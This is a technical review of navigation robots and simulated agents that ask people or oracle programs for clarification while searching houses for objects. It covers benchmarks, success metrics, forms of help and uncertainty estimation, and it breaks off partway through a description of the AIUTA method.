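# Navigation agents that ask people for help or clarification

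## What it means for a navigating agent to ask

A navigation agent that asks for help is a real or simulated robot that moves towards a goal and can stop to ask a person a question when it is unsure of the goal, the route or what its camera shows. Researchers in robotics, computer vision and language processing have worked on such agents since about 2019, mostly on ones that navigate inside houses. The agent is called the navigator, and whoever answers its questions is called the helper.

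Suppose a robot is standing in the hallway of a house it has never entered, and its owner says "find the chair". The house has six chairs: four around a dining table, one in a bedroom, and one at a desk in the study, which is the one the owner means. Such cases are common in the field. *VL-LN Bench* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) opens with the instruction "Search for the chair" in a house with seven of them. In CoIN, the test collection that Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2024) built for *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, each target has on average about five distractors, meaning other objects of the same kind.

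The robot lacks four separate pieces of information: which chair the owner means, which room to search, which corridor leads there, and whether a chair it sees is the right one. Even if it learned one of these, it might not know the next. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the same division from data in *Ask When It Pays*. They had a language model label the useful cues in five collections of human-written navigation texts, then grouped the cues by what each kind of answer would settle.

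| What the navigator lacks | A question that would supply it | What the helper must know |
|---|---|---|
| Which object | "What does the chair look like?" | The target's appearance |
| Where it is | "Which room is it in?" | The target's location |
| Which way to go | "Left or right at this junction?" | The layout, and where the navigator stands |
| Whether this is the one | "Is it the chair in front of me?" | The target, and the navigator's current view |

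One answer can tell a navigator both what an object looks like and where it is. In an example from *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a navigator searching for a washing machine asks at the start what the machine looks like. The reply describes a white-gray front-loading unit and adds that it is in the storage room. The navigator still has to ask for the way at step 14, and again in a hallway at step 198. *SAIN* uses a coarser division, between instance uncertainty (which object) and exploration uncertainty (which unseen part of the house). The finer division is more useful here because each gap in the navigator's knowledge calls for a different question.

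An agent sometimes needs a person to clear an obstacle rather than provide information. In a physical trial in *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot returned to a room and found that the door, which was open when the robot left, was now shut. It asked a person nearby to open the door.

### The task, step by step

At each step *t* the navigator receives an observation *o*ₜ, usually a colour image with a depth reading for each point, and an estimate *l*ₜ of its own position. It also has the original instruction *y*₀ and the record *h*ₜ of all questions and answers so far. Cao and colleagues write the rule for the next action *a*ₜ as

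*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *l*ₜ, *y*₀, *h*ₜ)

The policy π uses those four inputs to assign a probability to each available action, and the navigator chooses an action based on these probabilities. It can go forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by a fixed angle (30 degrees here, 15 in some other set-ups), ask, or stop. Several recent navigators instead choose a spot on the floor or a point in the camera image and leave the small movements to a path planner.

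The ask action takes the place of a movement. The navigator writes a question, the helper replies, and the record *h* then includes the exchange, which can affect every later choice. In the system of Zhao and colleagues, the navigator ends each step by either asking a question, moving or stopping.

A navigating agent must also decide when to stop. In some early experiments it did not have to, because an episode ended in success as soon as the agent came near the goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) objected in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that this rewards an agent for reaching the goal by chance without recognising it. They recommended adding an action by which the agent declares that it has finished, and the field adopted it. An episode now ends when the agent takes that action or reaches the limit on its number of actions, which is 500 in CoIN.

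When the target is the chair at the desk, Huang and colleagues enlarge the box around it by 0.6 m on every side and mark all the walkable points inside. The navigator succeeds if it stops within 0.25 m of any of those points. If it stops beside a dining chair instead, the episode counts as a failure, even if it searched well.

### Helpers, oracles and scanned houses

The helper can be a person, but in most experiments it is a program, because there are thousands of test episodes, too many for volunteers to handle. A simulated helper that has information hidden from the navigator is called an oracle. Taioli and colleagues state the usual assumption that the user the oracle replaces knows the target in full detail and answers truthfully.

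Which of the four gaps an oracle can close depends on the information it has. In *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026), the oracle has a picture of the target, so it can describe a chair's colour or the desk beside it but cannot give directions from the robot's position. The oracle of Huang and colleagues has the target's attributes, its location and the plan of the whole house. Sheng and colleagues use a second AI model as a guide and give it the navigator's position, the target's position and the shortest path between them. The navigator receives only the guide's sentences, never coordinates or the map. A sentence from a helper with access to the shortest path is still very useful, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what information the helper had.

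Most of the houses are scans of real buildings. Matterport3D, a widely used collection, contains 3D scans of 90 buildings, and Anderson and colleagues counted an average of 24.5 rooms per house. A simulator such as Habitat renders what a camera would see from any point inside a scan, so a navigator can move through the house without a physical robot. Other experiments use scenes that artists modelled. Zhao and colleagues chose Isaac Sim, a simulator with scenes that record the identity, room and position of every object, which let them control the number of distractors.

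Simulation makes experiments repeatable because two research groups can start their navigators on the same spot in the same hallway. Roboticists have long been wary of it, though, and Anderson and colleagues quote the old joke that simulations are "doomed to succeed". Physical trials remain small. In *GG-Nav*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent a four-legged robot to find one particular chair among three distractors and one plant among seven, while a person answered its questions through a computer interface. Sheng and colleagues' robot, the one that met the closed door, completed three tasks over two days.

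### Success rate and path length

Success rate (SR) is the percentage of episodes in which the navigator stops close enough to the target.

SR ignores detours, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of episodes, *S*ᵢ is 1 if episode *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the navigator took. Suppose the shortest path is 10 m in all four episodes. The navigator walks 10 m in the first, 12.5 m in the second and 20 m in the third, and fails in the fourth. The episodes score 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2.3, so SPL is 2.3 / 4, or 57.5%.

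Both measures depend heavily on what "close enough" means. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as the typical radius in route following. That is too loose for our robot, because a circle of that radius could include the whole dining table and its four chairs. Zhao and colleagues scored the same runs of their navigator at three radii and got 66.5% at 3 m, 35.3% at 1.5 m and 14.2% at 0.5 m. A strict radius, however, can fail a navigator that has found the right object. In one run by Sheng and colleagues, the navigator found the right bookcase and the guide confirmed it, but the run failed because the navigator stopped 0.73 m from the reference point and the limit was 0.25 m.

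Many papers also report the oracle success rate, a looser measure that gives the share of episodes in which the navigator came within the radius at any moment, whether or not it stopped there. The name is unrelated to the oracle that answers questions. The two rates can differ widely. On the category-only task, the best navigator that Huang and colleagues trained reached the target's surroundings in 56.8% of episodes but succeeded in only 20.2%. It often got to the right place and then failed to recognise the target or stop at it.

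The only effort SPL measures is distance travelled. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent can therefore turn on the spot without lowering its SPL. Similarly, an agent that asked a question at every step would lose no SPL, and would probably gain some by taking a more direct route. A third figure, the question count (NQ), therefore records how often the agent asks, usually as the average number of questions per episode.

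### A route, any chair, or one chair

Navigation research has three main kinds of task, and the need for questions differs sharply among them.

In route following, the instruction describes the way. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent told to climb the stairs, walk past a living-room table, turn left and take the middle door. Such an instruction can be hard to follow, but it includes the destination. Asking questions helps but isn't essential. On 100 route-following episodes, Sheng and colleagues' navigator succeeded in 86% without asking and in 100% when it could ask, with 1.66 questions per episode on average.

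The second kind is object search, in which the navigator is given only a category and any member of it counts, so all six chairs are correct. Batra and colleagues note that a robot that starts beside one chair but stops at a distant one still succeeds, though with a low SPL, because the formula uses the shortest path to the nearest chair.

In instance goal navigation, the third kind, only one particular chair is the correct target. Zhu and colleagues formally define the difference for an instruction that names a category *c*. In object search, any object of that category in the house is a correct target, while in instance search only a single object *v*\* is. Both tasks can use exactly the same instruction.

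That is why instance search is often impossible without more information. Suppose the owner is equally likely to have meant any of the six chairs. The robot hears the same words and sees the same rooms whichever chair the owner meant, so its behaviour can't depend on which one it was, and the chair it stops at will be right in one case out of six. Better cameras and maps don't improve those odds. The robot can do better only if the owner tells it more, or if two chairs happen to stand so close together that one stopping point serves both.

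A person can also give the extra detail at the start. Zorzi and colleagues wrote descriptions of each target at six levels of detail, from plain "bed" up to "blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand". Full descriptions help less than one might expect, even though in principle they remove the ambiguity. A navigator that Huang and colleagues trained for object search succeeded in 59.3% of episodes when any object of the category counted, but in only 14.8% when it had to find one particular object and was given only the category. Their best navigator reached 25.0% when it was given a full description and was also allowed to ask questions. Ambiguity explains only part of the drop from 59.3%. Finding one particular chair takes a longer search than finding the nearest one, and the navigators often failed to match a written description to what the camera showed.

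Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit. With a full description of the target but no questions, their navigator succeeded in 20.0% of episodes; with questions, it succeeded in 35.3%. A description tells the robot which chair to look for, but the robot must still find the study on its own. People can succeed with little extra help. When Huang and colleagues had one person navigate, starting with only the target's category, and another person help, the pairs succeeded in 93 of 100 episodes with about two questions per episode.

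### From help signals to written questions

Gu and colleagues sort the field by how much the agent and the person can communicate. At the lowest level, the agent gets one instruction and no further contact. At the next level, where asking began, the agent can only signal that it needs help. In 2019, VNLA and HANNA trained neural networks to search for objects indoors and decide when to request help, which came as a short direction such as "go left" or an easier subtask. At the highest level, the agent converses, and the first data for this came from collections of human dialogue such as CVDN. Since 2024, language models have written the questions. Taioli and colleagues combined two existing models, one of which also reads images, into an agent that asks open-ended questions about the target without extra training. Huang and colleagues then added questions about the route and provided 41,891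 example journeys for training models to ask.

Progress has been rapid in 2026. In October, Zhu and colleagues reached 42.0% on the benchmark of Huang and colleagues with a small model trained for the purpose. That month, Sheng and colleagues reported 99% on the same benchmark and 100% on CoIN, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as both navigator and guide. They ran 100 episodes on each benchmark, with about three questions per episode. Their two scores reflect a strong navigator paired with a guide that could see the shortest path. They ran a comparison without questions only on route following, so how much asking contributed to the instance-search results is unknown.

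The builder of a navigator that asks for help must first decide who will answer and in what form, since a helper with a photograph can answer different questions from a helper with a floor plan. The navigator then needs to measure its own uncertainty, judge when that uncertainty justifies an interruption, choose a question, and use the answer to guide its movement, perhaps long after the conversation. The builder must also decide whether to train a model to do all this or prompt a general one, and must design a test that can distinguish success due to well-chosen questions from success due to an oracle's generous answers. Real helpers can also misunderstand the person they are helping. In the human pairs studied by Huang and colleagues, some failures arose because the two people were talking about different objects. Finally, the builder must determine which decisions the navigator should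 leave to a person.

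## Choosing the helper and the form of help

When the robot in the hallway asks for help finding the chair, its owner could steer it by remote control, dictate the next few moves, describe the way to the study, describe the chair, or answer only yes or no. The table lists these forms of help by how much of the work the helper does, starting with the most.

| Form of help | Example | What the navigator still has to do |
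|---|---|---|
| Next action | The helper turns the robot 30 degrees to the left | Decide when to ask |
| Subgoal | "Turn 60 degrees left, go forward two steps" | Convert the words into moves, then carry on alone |
| Route | "Go down the hall, past the bathroom, into the room with the bookshelf" | Recognise the landmarks and keep its place in the directions |
| Description of the target | "It's wooden, with a green cushion" | Search the house and compare every chair with the description |
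| Yes or no | "Is it the chair in front of me?" "No." | Find the candidates and think of the right question |

A single reply from the bottom of the table can still help more than one from the top. When the robot is in front of the right chair, a "yes" ends the search, while a single action may only turn the robot slightly. Replies also differ in how long they stay useful. A description of the chair remains true wherever the robot goes, but "turn left" is correct only for one position and heading.

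Success rates under different forms of help can't be compared directly, because they depend on both the navigator and the helper. For example, a robot with a broken camera that has to find a particular chair would succeed nearly every time if the helper supplied the correct action at every step. If the helper only answered yes or no, the same robot would nearly always fail, because it would rarely find a chair to ask about. A fair comparison keeps the navigator, the houses and the task the same and changes only the help. Several research groups have run such comparisons, and their results are the best guide to choosing a form of help.

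### An advisor that dictates the next moves

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task known as VNLA. A person asks for an object in a certain kind of room, such as a pillow in one of the bedrooms, and doesn't need to know the way there. The navigator has one camera, but no map and no reading of its own position. It succeeds if it stops within 2 m of a suitable object.

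An oracle called the advisor is available throughout. The navigator can only signal that it is lost, and the advisor replies with a subgoal, the next four actions on the shortest path. A template converts these actions into a sentence and merges repeated turns, so two right turns of 30 degrees become "turn 60 degrees right". In one test run, the navigator had to find a towel in the kitchen. It ignored two towels in a bathroom, got lost in an unfamiliar part of the house, and used up its two requests for help. The second subgoal brought the right towel into view, and the navigator went the rest of the way alone.

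Asking more often can only help a navigator whose advisor is always right, so Nguyen and colleagues limited the number of requests. The limit *B* is

*B* = *T* · τ / *k*

where *T* is the number of steps the navigator may take, *k* is the number of actions in each subgoal, and τ is the share of the steps that the advisor may dictate. They set *k* to 4 and τ to 0.4. The longest episodes allow 25 steps, which gives a limit of 2.5, and the program rounds this at random to two or three requests. Two or three requests may sound modest, but they let the advisor dictate about 40% of the journey.

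The navigator learns when to use its requests from a rule-based teacher, a program that is present only in training. The teacher marks a step as a good moment to ask if any of these conditions holds:

- the navigator is more than 8 m from the shortest path;
- its probabilities are spread almost evenly over the available actions;
- it has been in the same place for nine steps;
- it has at least as many requests left as steps;
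- it is at the goal but is about to walk on.

A neural network then learns to imitate the teacher's choices. In houses it had not seen before, the navigator succeeded in 34.5% of episodes with these learned requests, compared with 25.1% when it asked at random moments and 20.0% when it used all its requests at the start.

Only a program that knows the goal's location can detect that the navigator has strayed from the path or is about to walk past the goal. Nguyen and colleagues expected a network to learn to recognise this from the camera image, but it mostly failed. When they trained it with only those two rules, success in new houses was between 5.6% and 8.8%, depending on the distance they allowed, against 6.4% for a navigator that never asked. The other three rules alone gave 35.5%, slightly more than all five together. Those three need no training, because the navigator can check its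 own confusion, its lack of movement and its remaining requests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the navigator had memorised the training houses and rarely went wrong in them, so the network had few examples of straying to learn from.

They also tested whether it would be better for the advisor to take over the controls. In new houses, the success rate was 32.2% when the advisor took over silently, 34.6% when it took over and also stated the subgoal, and 34.5% when it only stated the subgoal, as the standard advisor does. Giving instructions therefore worked as well as taking over. However, the template sentences are very easy to interpret, and the navigators that had to learn them needed 100,000 rounds of training instead of 70,000 to reach a similar level.

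### Assistants around the building

An advisor that is always available and answers in templates is convenient for an experiment but unlike most human help. *Help, Anna! Visual Navigation with Natural Multimodal Assistance* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) introduces HANNA, in which simulated assistants are placed around a house, each able to give directions for only certain routes. The navigator can ask for help only within 2 m of an assistant. The assistant replies with directions that a person had written for that route and a picture of the place where the navigator should leave it.

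The assistant picks the route as follows. For each route *r* that it knows, it finds the point on the route that is nearest to any goal:

*D*(*r*) = min *d*(*g*, *v*), over all goals *g* and all points *v* on *r*

Here *d* is walking distance. The assistant chooses the route with the smallest *D* and tells the navigator to leave it at that nearest point. This brings the navigator closer to the goal but often not all the way there, so it may have to find another assistant. Nguyen and Daumé compare this to taking the subway, where a passenger rides part of one line, gets off and walks to the next.

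The assistants are described as not omniscient because each is familiar with only part of the house, but they still know a great deal. They choose routes by the true distance to the goal, and when the navigator leaves a route, it also receives a picture of the view at the goal. It can then look for a match to that picture, which is much easier than looking for an object, such as a mug, that it has never seen.

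Directions written by people are expensive, so Nguyen and Daumé worked out how few would be enough. A house in their collection has about 125 locations on average, and writing separate directions from each location to every other would take 15,500 texts. They proposed arranging the locations as a tree and writing directions from each one to the locations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps above it, and back. A navigator can get from any location to any other by combining a few of these. For *N* locations this takes at most 2*N* log₂ *N* texts, or about 1,740 for 125 locations. They ultimately reused an existing collection of route descriptions instead, which gave them about 211 routes per house.

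The table gives the success rates for both systems, in houses from the training set and in new ones.

| | Training houses, no help | Training houses, with help | New houses, no help | New houses, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNLA | 28.4% | 52.1% | 6.4% | 34.5% |
| HANNA | 17.2% | 86.7% | 8.1% | 45.4% |

Differences between the two setups could explain why HANNA's assistants look far more helpful than VNLA's advisor. HANNA's navigator had 50 steps, against at most 25 in VNLA, and had no fixed limit on requests, averaging 4.4 per task in new houses. HANNA counted any object of the right type as a success, while VNLA also required it to be in the right kind of room. HANNA's replies covered whole routes and included a picture of the goal.

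The comparisons within HANNA are more informative. In new houses, the navigator succeeded in 29.9% of tasks with pictures alone and 45.4% when written directions were added. In training houses the directions made little difference (84.3% without them and 86.7% with them), probably because the navigator had already learned the layouts. Nguyen and Daumé also tested a navigator that followed every route perfectly but otherwise made its own choices, and it succeeded in 79.0% of tasks in new houses. The ordinary navigator therefore lost about 34 percentage points by misinterpreting good directions, roughly as much as it had gained by asking for them. In VNLA, where the replies were short and formulaic, taking over the controls brought no improvement. More natural answers can help a navigator more, but they are also easier to misinterpret.

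### Recorded conversations

Neither of these navigators could ask a specific question. To find out what people ask, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (*Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, 2019) had pairs of people navigate simulated houses together and published 2,050 of their conversations as the CVDN dataset. Both people saw a hint, such as "The goal room contains a plant", that matched two to four rooms in the house. One person, the navigator, moved around and could type a question at any time. The other saw the navigator's view and an animation of the next five steps on the shortest path, and typed the answers. After guessing the wrong room, the navigator had to ask a question before moving again.

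A typical conversation had three questions and three answers. More than 90% of conversations contained a phrase, such as "turn slightly to your right", that makes sense only from the navigator's position. In 13%, an answer was meaningless without its question, as when a navigator asked whether to turn left down a hallway and the helper typed "ya". In about one conversation in eight, somebody had to correct a mistake.

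Thomason and colleagues used the conversations to define a test called Navigation from Dialog History. They cut each conversation at every exchange, which produced 7,415 test cases. In each case the program starts where the human navigator was standing, reads the name of the target object and the conversation up to that point, and then moves. Its score is its progress towards the goal room in metres:

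progress = *d*(start, goal room) − *d*(end, goal room)

A program that starts 18 m from the goal room and stops 15 m from it scores 3. The table shows the average score in new houses for programs that read different amounts of the conversation.

| What the program reads | Progress in new houses |
|---|---|
| No words at all, only the camera images | 1.74 m |
| The name of the target object | 1.90 m |
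| The name and the last answer | 2.05 m |
| The name and the last question and answer | 2.27 m |
| The name and the whole conversation | 2.35 m |

In Thomason and colleagues' tests, the program that read the whole conversation did significantly better than the one that read only the object's name. Its lead over the programs that read just the last answer or the last exchange was too small to rule out chance, so the tests only partly support their conclusion that looking further back in the conversation helps. The gains were also small in absolute terms, and even the program that read the whole conversation was far behind human navigators, who made about 8.5 m of progress after an exchange. The program was an early, simple network, and a stronger one might have made better use of the earlier exchanges.

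A more basic limit is that a program can't get answers to new questions from a recording. Suppose the human navigator asked about a hallway and the helper said to go left. If a program turns right there and ends up in the kitchen, it can't ask the helper how to get back. Nguyen and Daumé criticized CVDN for this, noting that help is unavailable once the navigator leaves the recorded path. Navigation from Dialog History therefore tests only whether a program can use answers. The program never decides to ask anything, and it benefits from questions that a person thought of.

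### A guide who can't see the navigator

To also test how well a navigator asks for help, researchers need a helper that can respond to whatever the navigator says. Han, Min and colleagues (2025) built one in *DialNav* and objected to how much earlier helpers knew. The helpers in HANNA, CVDN and Just Ask (another early system whose navigator could request help) all knew exactly where the navigator was. Such a helper can reply as well to the single word "help" as to a careful question, so a navigator gains nothing by learning to ask well.

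In DialNav, the guide has the plan of the house and knows the goal room but can't see the navigator, so the navigator has to describe its surroundings. The guide uses the description to work out where the navigator is and gives directions from there.

Han and colleagues first had pairs of people do the task and collected 2,231 conversations. Navigators in DialNav described their surroundings when they asked for help, mentioning for example a glass table on the left, a bed on the right and doors open to a balcony, whereas a navigator in CVDN might ask only "Should I exit this room?" In a sample of 100 episodes, 97% of the opening questions described the scene. Questions averaged 28 words, and episodes averaged 1.9 exchanges, compared with about three in CVDN. Working out where the navigator was took effort, so the guides tended to give long directions once they had done it.

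Programs did much worse. Han and colleagues tested a navigator that couldn't ask for help, one that talked to the remote guide, and one whose guide was told the navigator's true position. The table shows how often each succeeded.

| | Training houses | New houses (validation set) | New houses (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | 18.2% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Dialogue with the remote guide | 27.0% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
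| Dialogue, guide knows the position | 31.4% | 19.8% | 17.3% |

In new houses, asking made the navigator slightly worse. The guide's estimate of the navigator's position was off by about 22 m on average, so its directions often began in the wrong part of the house. The shortest path from start to goal averaged 31 m in these episodes. The navigator also explored less when it had directions to follow. It passed through the goal room in 33.3% of the validation episodes without dialogue and 20.7% with dialogue. Giving the guide the true position turned the small loss into a gain of more than four points.

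The guide's position errors were just as large in the training houses, yet dialogue raised success there by almost nine points, so correct directions can't fully explain the gain. The guide's answers also often described the goal room, and a navigator already trained in the house may have found the room from the description.

A year later, the same group roughly doubled these success rates, from 30.8% to 58.2% in training houses and from 14.5% to 29.1% in new ones (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation*). They used language models to turn existing route descriptions into 238,000 practice conversations for about $400; the original human conversations had cost about $7,500. They also improved the navigator's training and the part of the guide that estimates the navigator's position. Given questions that people had written in new houses,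 the guide placed the navigator within 3 m of its true position 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%.

However, the improved navigator asks for help more often than most people would tolerate. In new houses it had 11.1 exchanges per episode, about one for every two moves, compared with 5.6 for the earlier system and fewer than two for people. The main comparison also lacks a version of the improved navigator with its questions switched off, so it doesn't show how much of the higher success rate came from asking.

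Han and colleagues also tested replacing one of the two programs with a person. When a person navigated new houses and the improved program guided them, the pair succeeded in 44.0% of episodes. When the program navigated and a person guided it, the pair succeeded in only 20.0%. As in HANNA, the navigating program had trouble using directions even from a competent helper.

### A language model as the helper

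A general language model can answer a new question without any training on dialogues. *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one as the oracle in 263 simulated houses. The navigator was also a general model, a small vision-language model prompted with a map of where it had been. It could ask the oracle for facts about the house and advice on the route. With questions, its success rate rose from 42.2% to 67.0% and its average journey fell from 40.9 m to 25.4 m.

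This is a large gain for two models with no special training for the task, but several details make it hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues got the 42.2% with a navigator prompted to write out its reasoning before acting. They list the 67.0% without that label, so the two runs may differ in more than the questions. They tested on a sample of 200 routes and let the navigator jump from point to point past any obstacles. With realistic collisions, the same kinds of navigator did far worse on tasks without dialogue. Lin and colleagues also don't report the number of questions, so the gain could have come from one good question per journey or from a question at every step.

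The choice of navigator mattered almost as much as the questions did. A second navigator, which kept a written summary of its journey instead of a map, had the same kind of oracle and succeeded in 84.6% of episodes, more than 17 points above the first. Lin and colleagues don't explain the gap. A navigator that already keeps its history in words may be able to combine that history more easily with advice in words.

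The oracle's replies mix two forms of help, facts about the house and directions. This makes it a realistic stand-in for a person, who would naturally offer both, but it also makes it hard to tell which form the navigator needed. The same is true of the oracle in VL-LN Bench. A benchmark could address this by reporting results separately for each form of help or by penalizing the navigator more for more revealing answers.

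### Matching the form of help to its use

The choice should start from what the real helper will know. An all-seeing oracle is a reasonable model of an operator who watches the robot's camera and position on a screen, but a poor model of an owner who answers a text message at work.

An operator at a screen can give subgoals. These suit a navigator that is bad at following directions, since VNLA's navigator did as well with spoken subgoals as when the advisor took control. But the operator has to be available when the navigator needs help, and each reply covers only a few actions. Subgoals therefore make most sense where someone is already on duty to watch the robot and it gets stuck only occasionally.

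If the helper knows the building but isn't watching the robot, a full route saves many messages. The robot should send its position if it can, because working out where the robot was is the step that helpers got wrong most often in DialNav. A robot that keeps a map of its surroundings can mark itself on the map, which is far more reliable than describing the furniture. If the robot can't report its position, its designers should test it with a guide who has to work the position out, or they will overestimate how well it will do. They should also measure how well it follows correct directions before they try to improve its questions, because poor use of good directions limited success in new houses in both HANNA and DialNav.

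An owner who knows the chair but doesn't know where the robot is should describe the chair. The description takes one message and stays valid if the robot gets lost. But it leaves the whole search to the robot, and Zhao and colleagues' navigator usually failed when given only a full description.

Yes-or-no questions work best at the end of the search, when the robot can send its owner a photograph of a chair and ask whether it's the right one. The owner can answer quickly without knowing the route. Human pairs did something similar in DialNav, where 14% of the exchanges after the first included a check that the navigator had reached the goal room. People sometimes give wrong answers, but a photograph at least prevents them from being mistaken about where the robot is.

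A sensible plan for the robot in the hallway is to ask for a description that includes the room, search for the study on its own, and send a photograph before it stops. It would need to ask for directions only if it failed to find the study, and it should send its position with that request.

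## Estimating what the agent does not know

To ask for help at the right moment, the robot looking for the chair needs to know how uncertain it is. It can't check its guesses against the truth, so it has to estimate this from the probabilities inside its models, the answers those models produce, and the wording of the instruction. The table lists five common signals of uncertainty.

| Signal | What the navigator computes | What the signal misses |
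|---|---|---|
| Spread over actions | How evenly its probabilities cover the available moves | A wrong turn with a high probability |
| Spread over answer words | How evenly its probabilities cover "yes", "no" and "I don't know" | A clear misreading of the image |
| Stated confidence | The percentage a model writes when asked how sure it is | Many failures, because the percentages are usually too high |
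| Agreement | Whether repeated answers, or answers from several viewpoints, match | A mistake that the model makes every time |
| Instruction detector | Whether the instruction covers the next move, according to a trained network | Mistakes in following a complete instruction |

A signal is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the navigator is right, so that about 80% of moves given a probability of 80% are correct. A badly calibrated signal can still be useful if it ranks the decisions that fail as more doubtful than the others. Ranking is enough to pick out the most doubtful tenth of decisions for a person to check. But under a rule such as "ask below 60%", the threshold corresponds to a 60% chance of being right only if the signal is calibrated.

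### Doubt about the next move

Most route-following navigators already compute a probability for every move, so the spread over actions costs nothing extra. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of move *i*. Entropy is zero when one move has all the probability and highest when all moves are equally likely. A simpler measure uses only the navigator's confidence in its chosen move. Han and colleagues used this measure in their improved DialNav navigator, which asks whenever its confidence falls below a preset threshold.

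Both measures can cause needless questions. If two doors lead to the study, the robot may give each a probability of 50% and ask which to take, although either would do. It is worse when the robot gives a wrong door a probability of 95% and doesn't ask.

Abraham, Garg and Dayoub (2024), in *To Ask or Not to Ask?*, found this second problem in HAMT, an existing route-following network. They trained a detector to flag the steps where HAMT's probabilities were close to even, and an oracle supplied the correct move at each flagged step. The detector caught only 8.1% of the wrong moves, which they attribute to HAMT making its errors with high confidence. The help therefore raised SPL only slightly, to 38.4% from about 38% for HAMT alone.

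A low score doesn't reliably indicate a bad move either. *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies an object-search navigator in which a vision-language model scores each possible move from 0 to 1. In 500 practice episodes, the researchers looked for the best-scoring route to the goal and recorded the lowest score along it. They then used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past errors, to keep every move of such a route available in at least 70% of new episodes. The resulting threshold allowed moves with scores as low as 0.06. Scores are low partly because each is the product of two others, one for the move and one for how promising the whole view is. Ruling out moves with such low scores would often block the way to the goal. With the adjusted threshold, the navigator turned back only when no move scored above 0.06, and its success rate rose from 81.0% to 86.0%. A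 navigator with a helper could ask a question instead of turning back.

Doubt about single moves is also a poor guide to whether a long journey will succeed. In *GroundControl*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran general vision-language models on 300 navigation tasks and ranked the episodes from most to least certain according to several signals. For each signal, they calculated the failure rate among the most certain episodes, recalculated it as they added less certain ones, and averaged the results. A lower average means that the signal tended to rate failed episodes as less certain. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a random order scored 0.48 and action entropy scored 0.38. On the longest tasks, where GPT-4o succeeded only 16.7% of the time, entropy scored 0.90, worse than the 0.83 for a random order. Entropy worked better for the newer GPT-5-mini, scoring 0.65 on the same tasks against 0.79 for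 a random order. However, this is a weak test of the usual signal, because entropy here measured how evenly the navigator had used its eight actions over the episode, not the model's own probabilities.

Darabi and colleagues' own score ranked the episodes almost perfectly, but it uses the true distance to the goal at every step. It also includes the share of the original distance that remains at the end, which nearly determines whether the episode succeeded. The score can help researchers analyse failures in a simulator, but a robot can't compute it without knowing where the goal is.

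### Asking the model how sure it is

A navigator built on a language model can ask the model how confident it is. Much of the evidence on these self-reports comes from other tasks, and it shows that the stated confidence is too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested coding agents by having models review finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the work was correct. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude. Telling the reviewing model to look for faults reduced the share of failed tasks that it confidently judged successful from 72% to 45%.

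*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same bias for three ways of prompting. It suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. If so, the robot should estimate its doubt before it picks a door. The stated levels of doubt were still useful for ranking, but they needed correction before they could be read as probabilities.

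*Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to navigation, which took place in the video game Minecraft. Step-by-step reasoning improved the agents' calibration, but they still had trouble judging their uncertainty when they had to infer an explanation from incomplete evidence, as a robot does when it guesses from a hallway which door leads to the study.

Signals from inside the model may be a better guide to what an agent does not know than the words it produces. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares ways to predict whether an agent's whole run will succeed. The probabilities of the words in the agent's output were the weakest predictor. Changes in those probabilities during the run were usually a better one, and the model's internal activations gave the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and environment. Builders can use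 activations only if they have access to the model's internals, which most commercial models do not allow.

An agent can also ask its model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This works with any model, but it is slow and can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. When Chen and colleagues tried it with their object-search navigator, the success rate was 74.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single query with the same selection rule. Repeating the queries also made the model process almost nine times as much text.

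A robot can also check what it saw by moving. If glare makes a green cushion look white, repeated questions about the same image will probably give the same wrong answer, but a view from the other side of the chair may show the right colour. The navigator in *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) keeps a map with separate estimates of uncertainty about geometry, meaning and appearance. A robot with such a map could detect that its uncertainty was low for the chair's shape but high for its colour, and take another look before asking the owner.

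### AIUTA: from a doubtful detail to a question

Taioli and colleagues built their agent for the CoIN task around the spread over answer words. Their method, AIUTA (Agent-user Interaction with UncerTainty Awareness), extends VLFM, an existing explorer that heads for whichever edge of the explored area looks most relevant to the target. AIUTA uses LLaVA, a small vision-language model, to process the images and GPT-4o to write the questions and compare descriptions.

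AIUTA starts work when an object detector reports a chair:

1. LLaVA describes the chair. GPT-4o writes questions about missing details, such as what the chair is made of, and LLaVA answers them from the same image.
2. LLaVA answers whether the image contains a chair at all. Unless the answer is a certain "yes", the robot goes on exploring.
3. GPT-4o, with instructions to assume that the description contains errors, turns each detail into a closed question, such as "Is the cushion green?" LLaVA must answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
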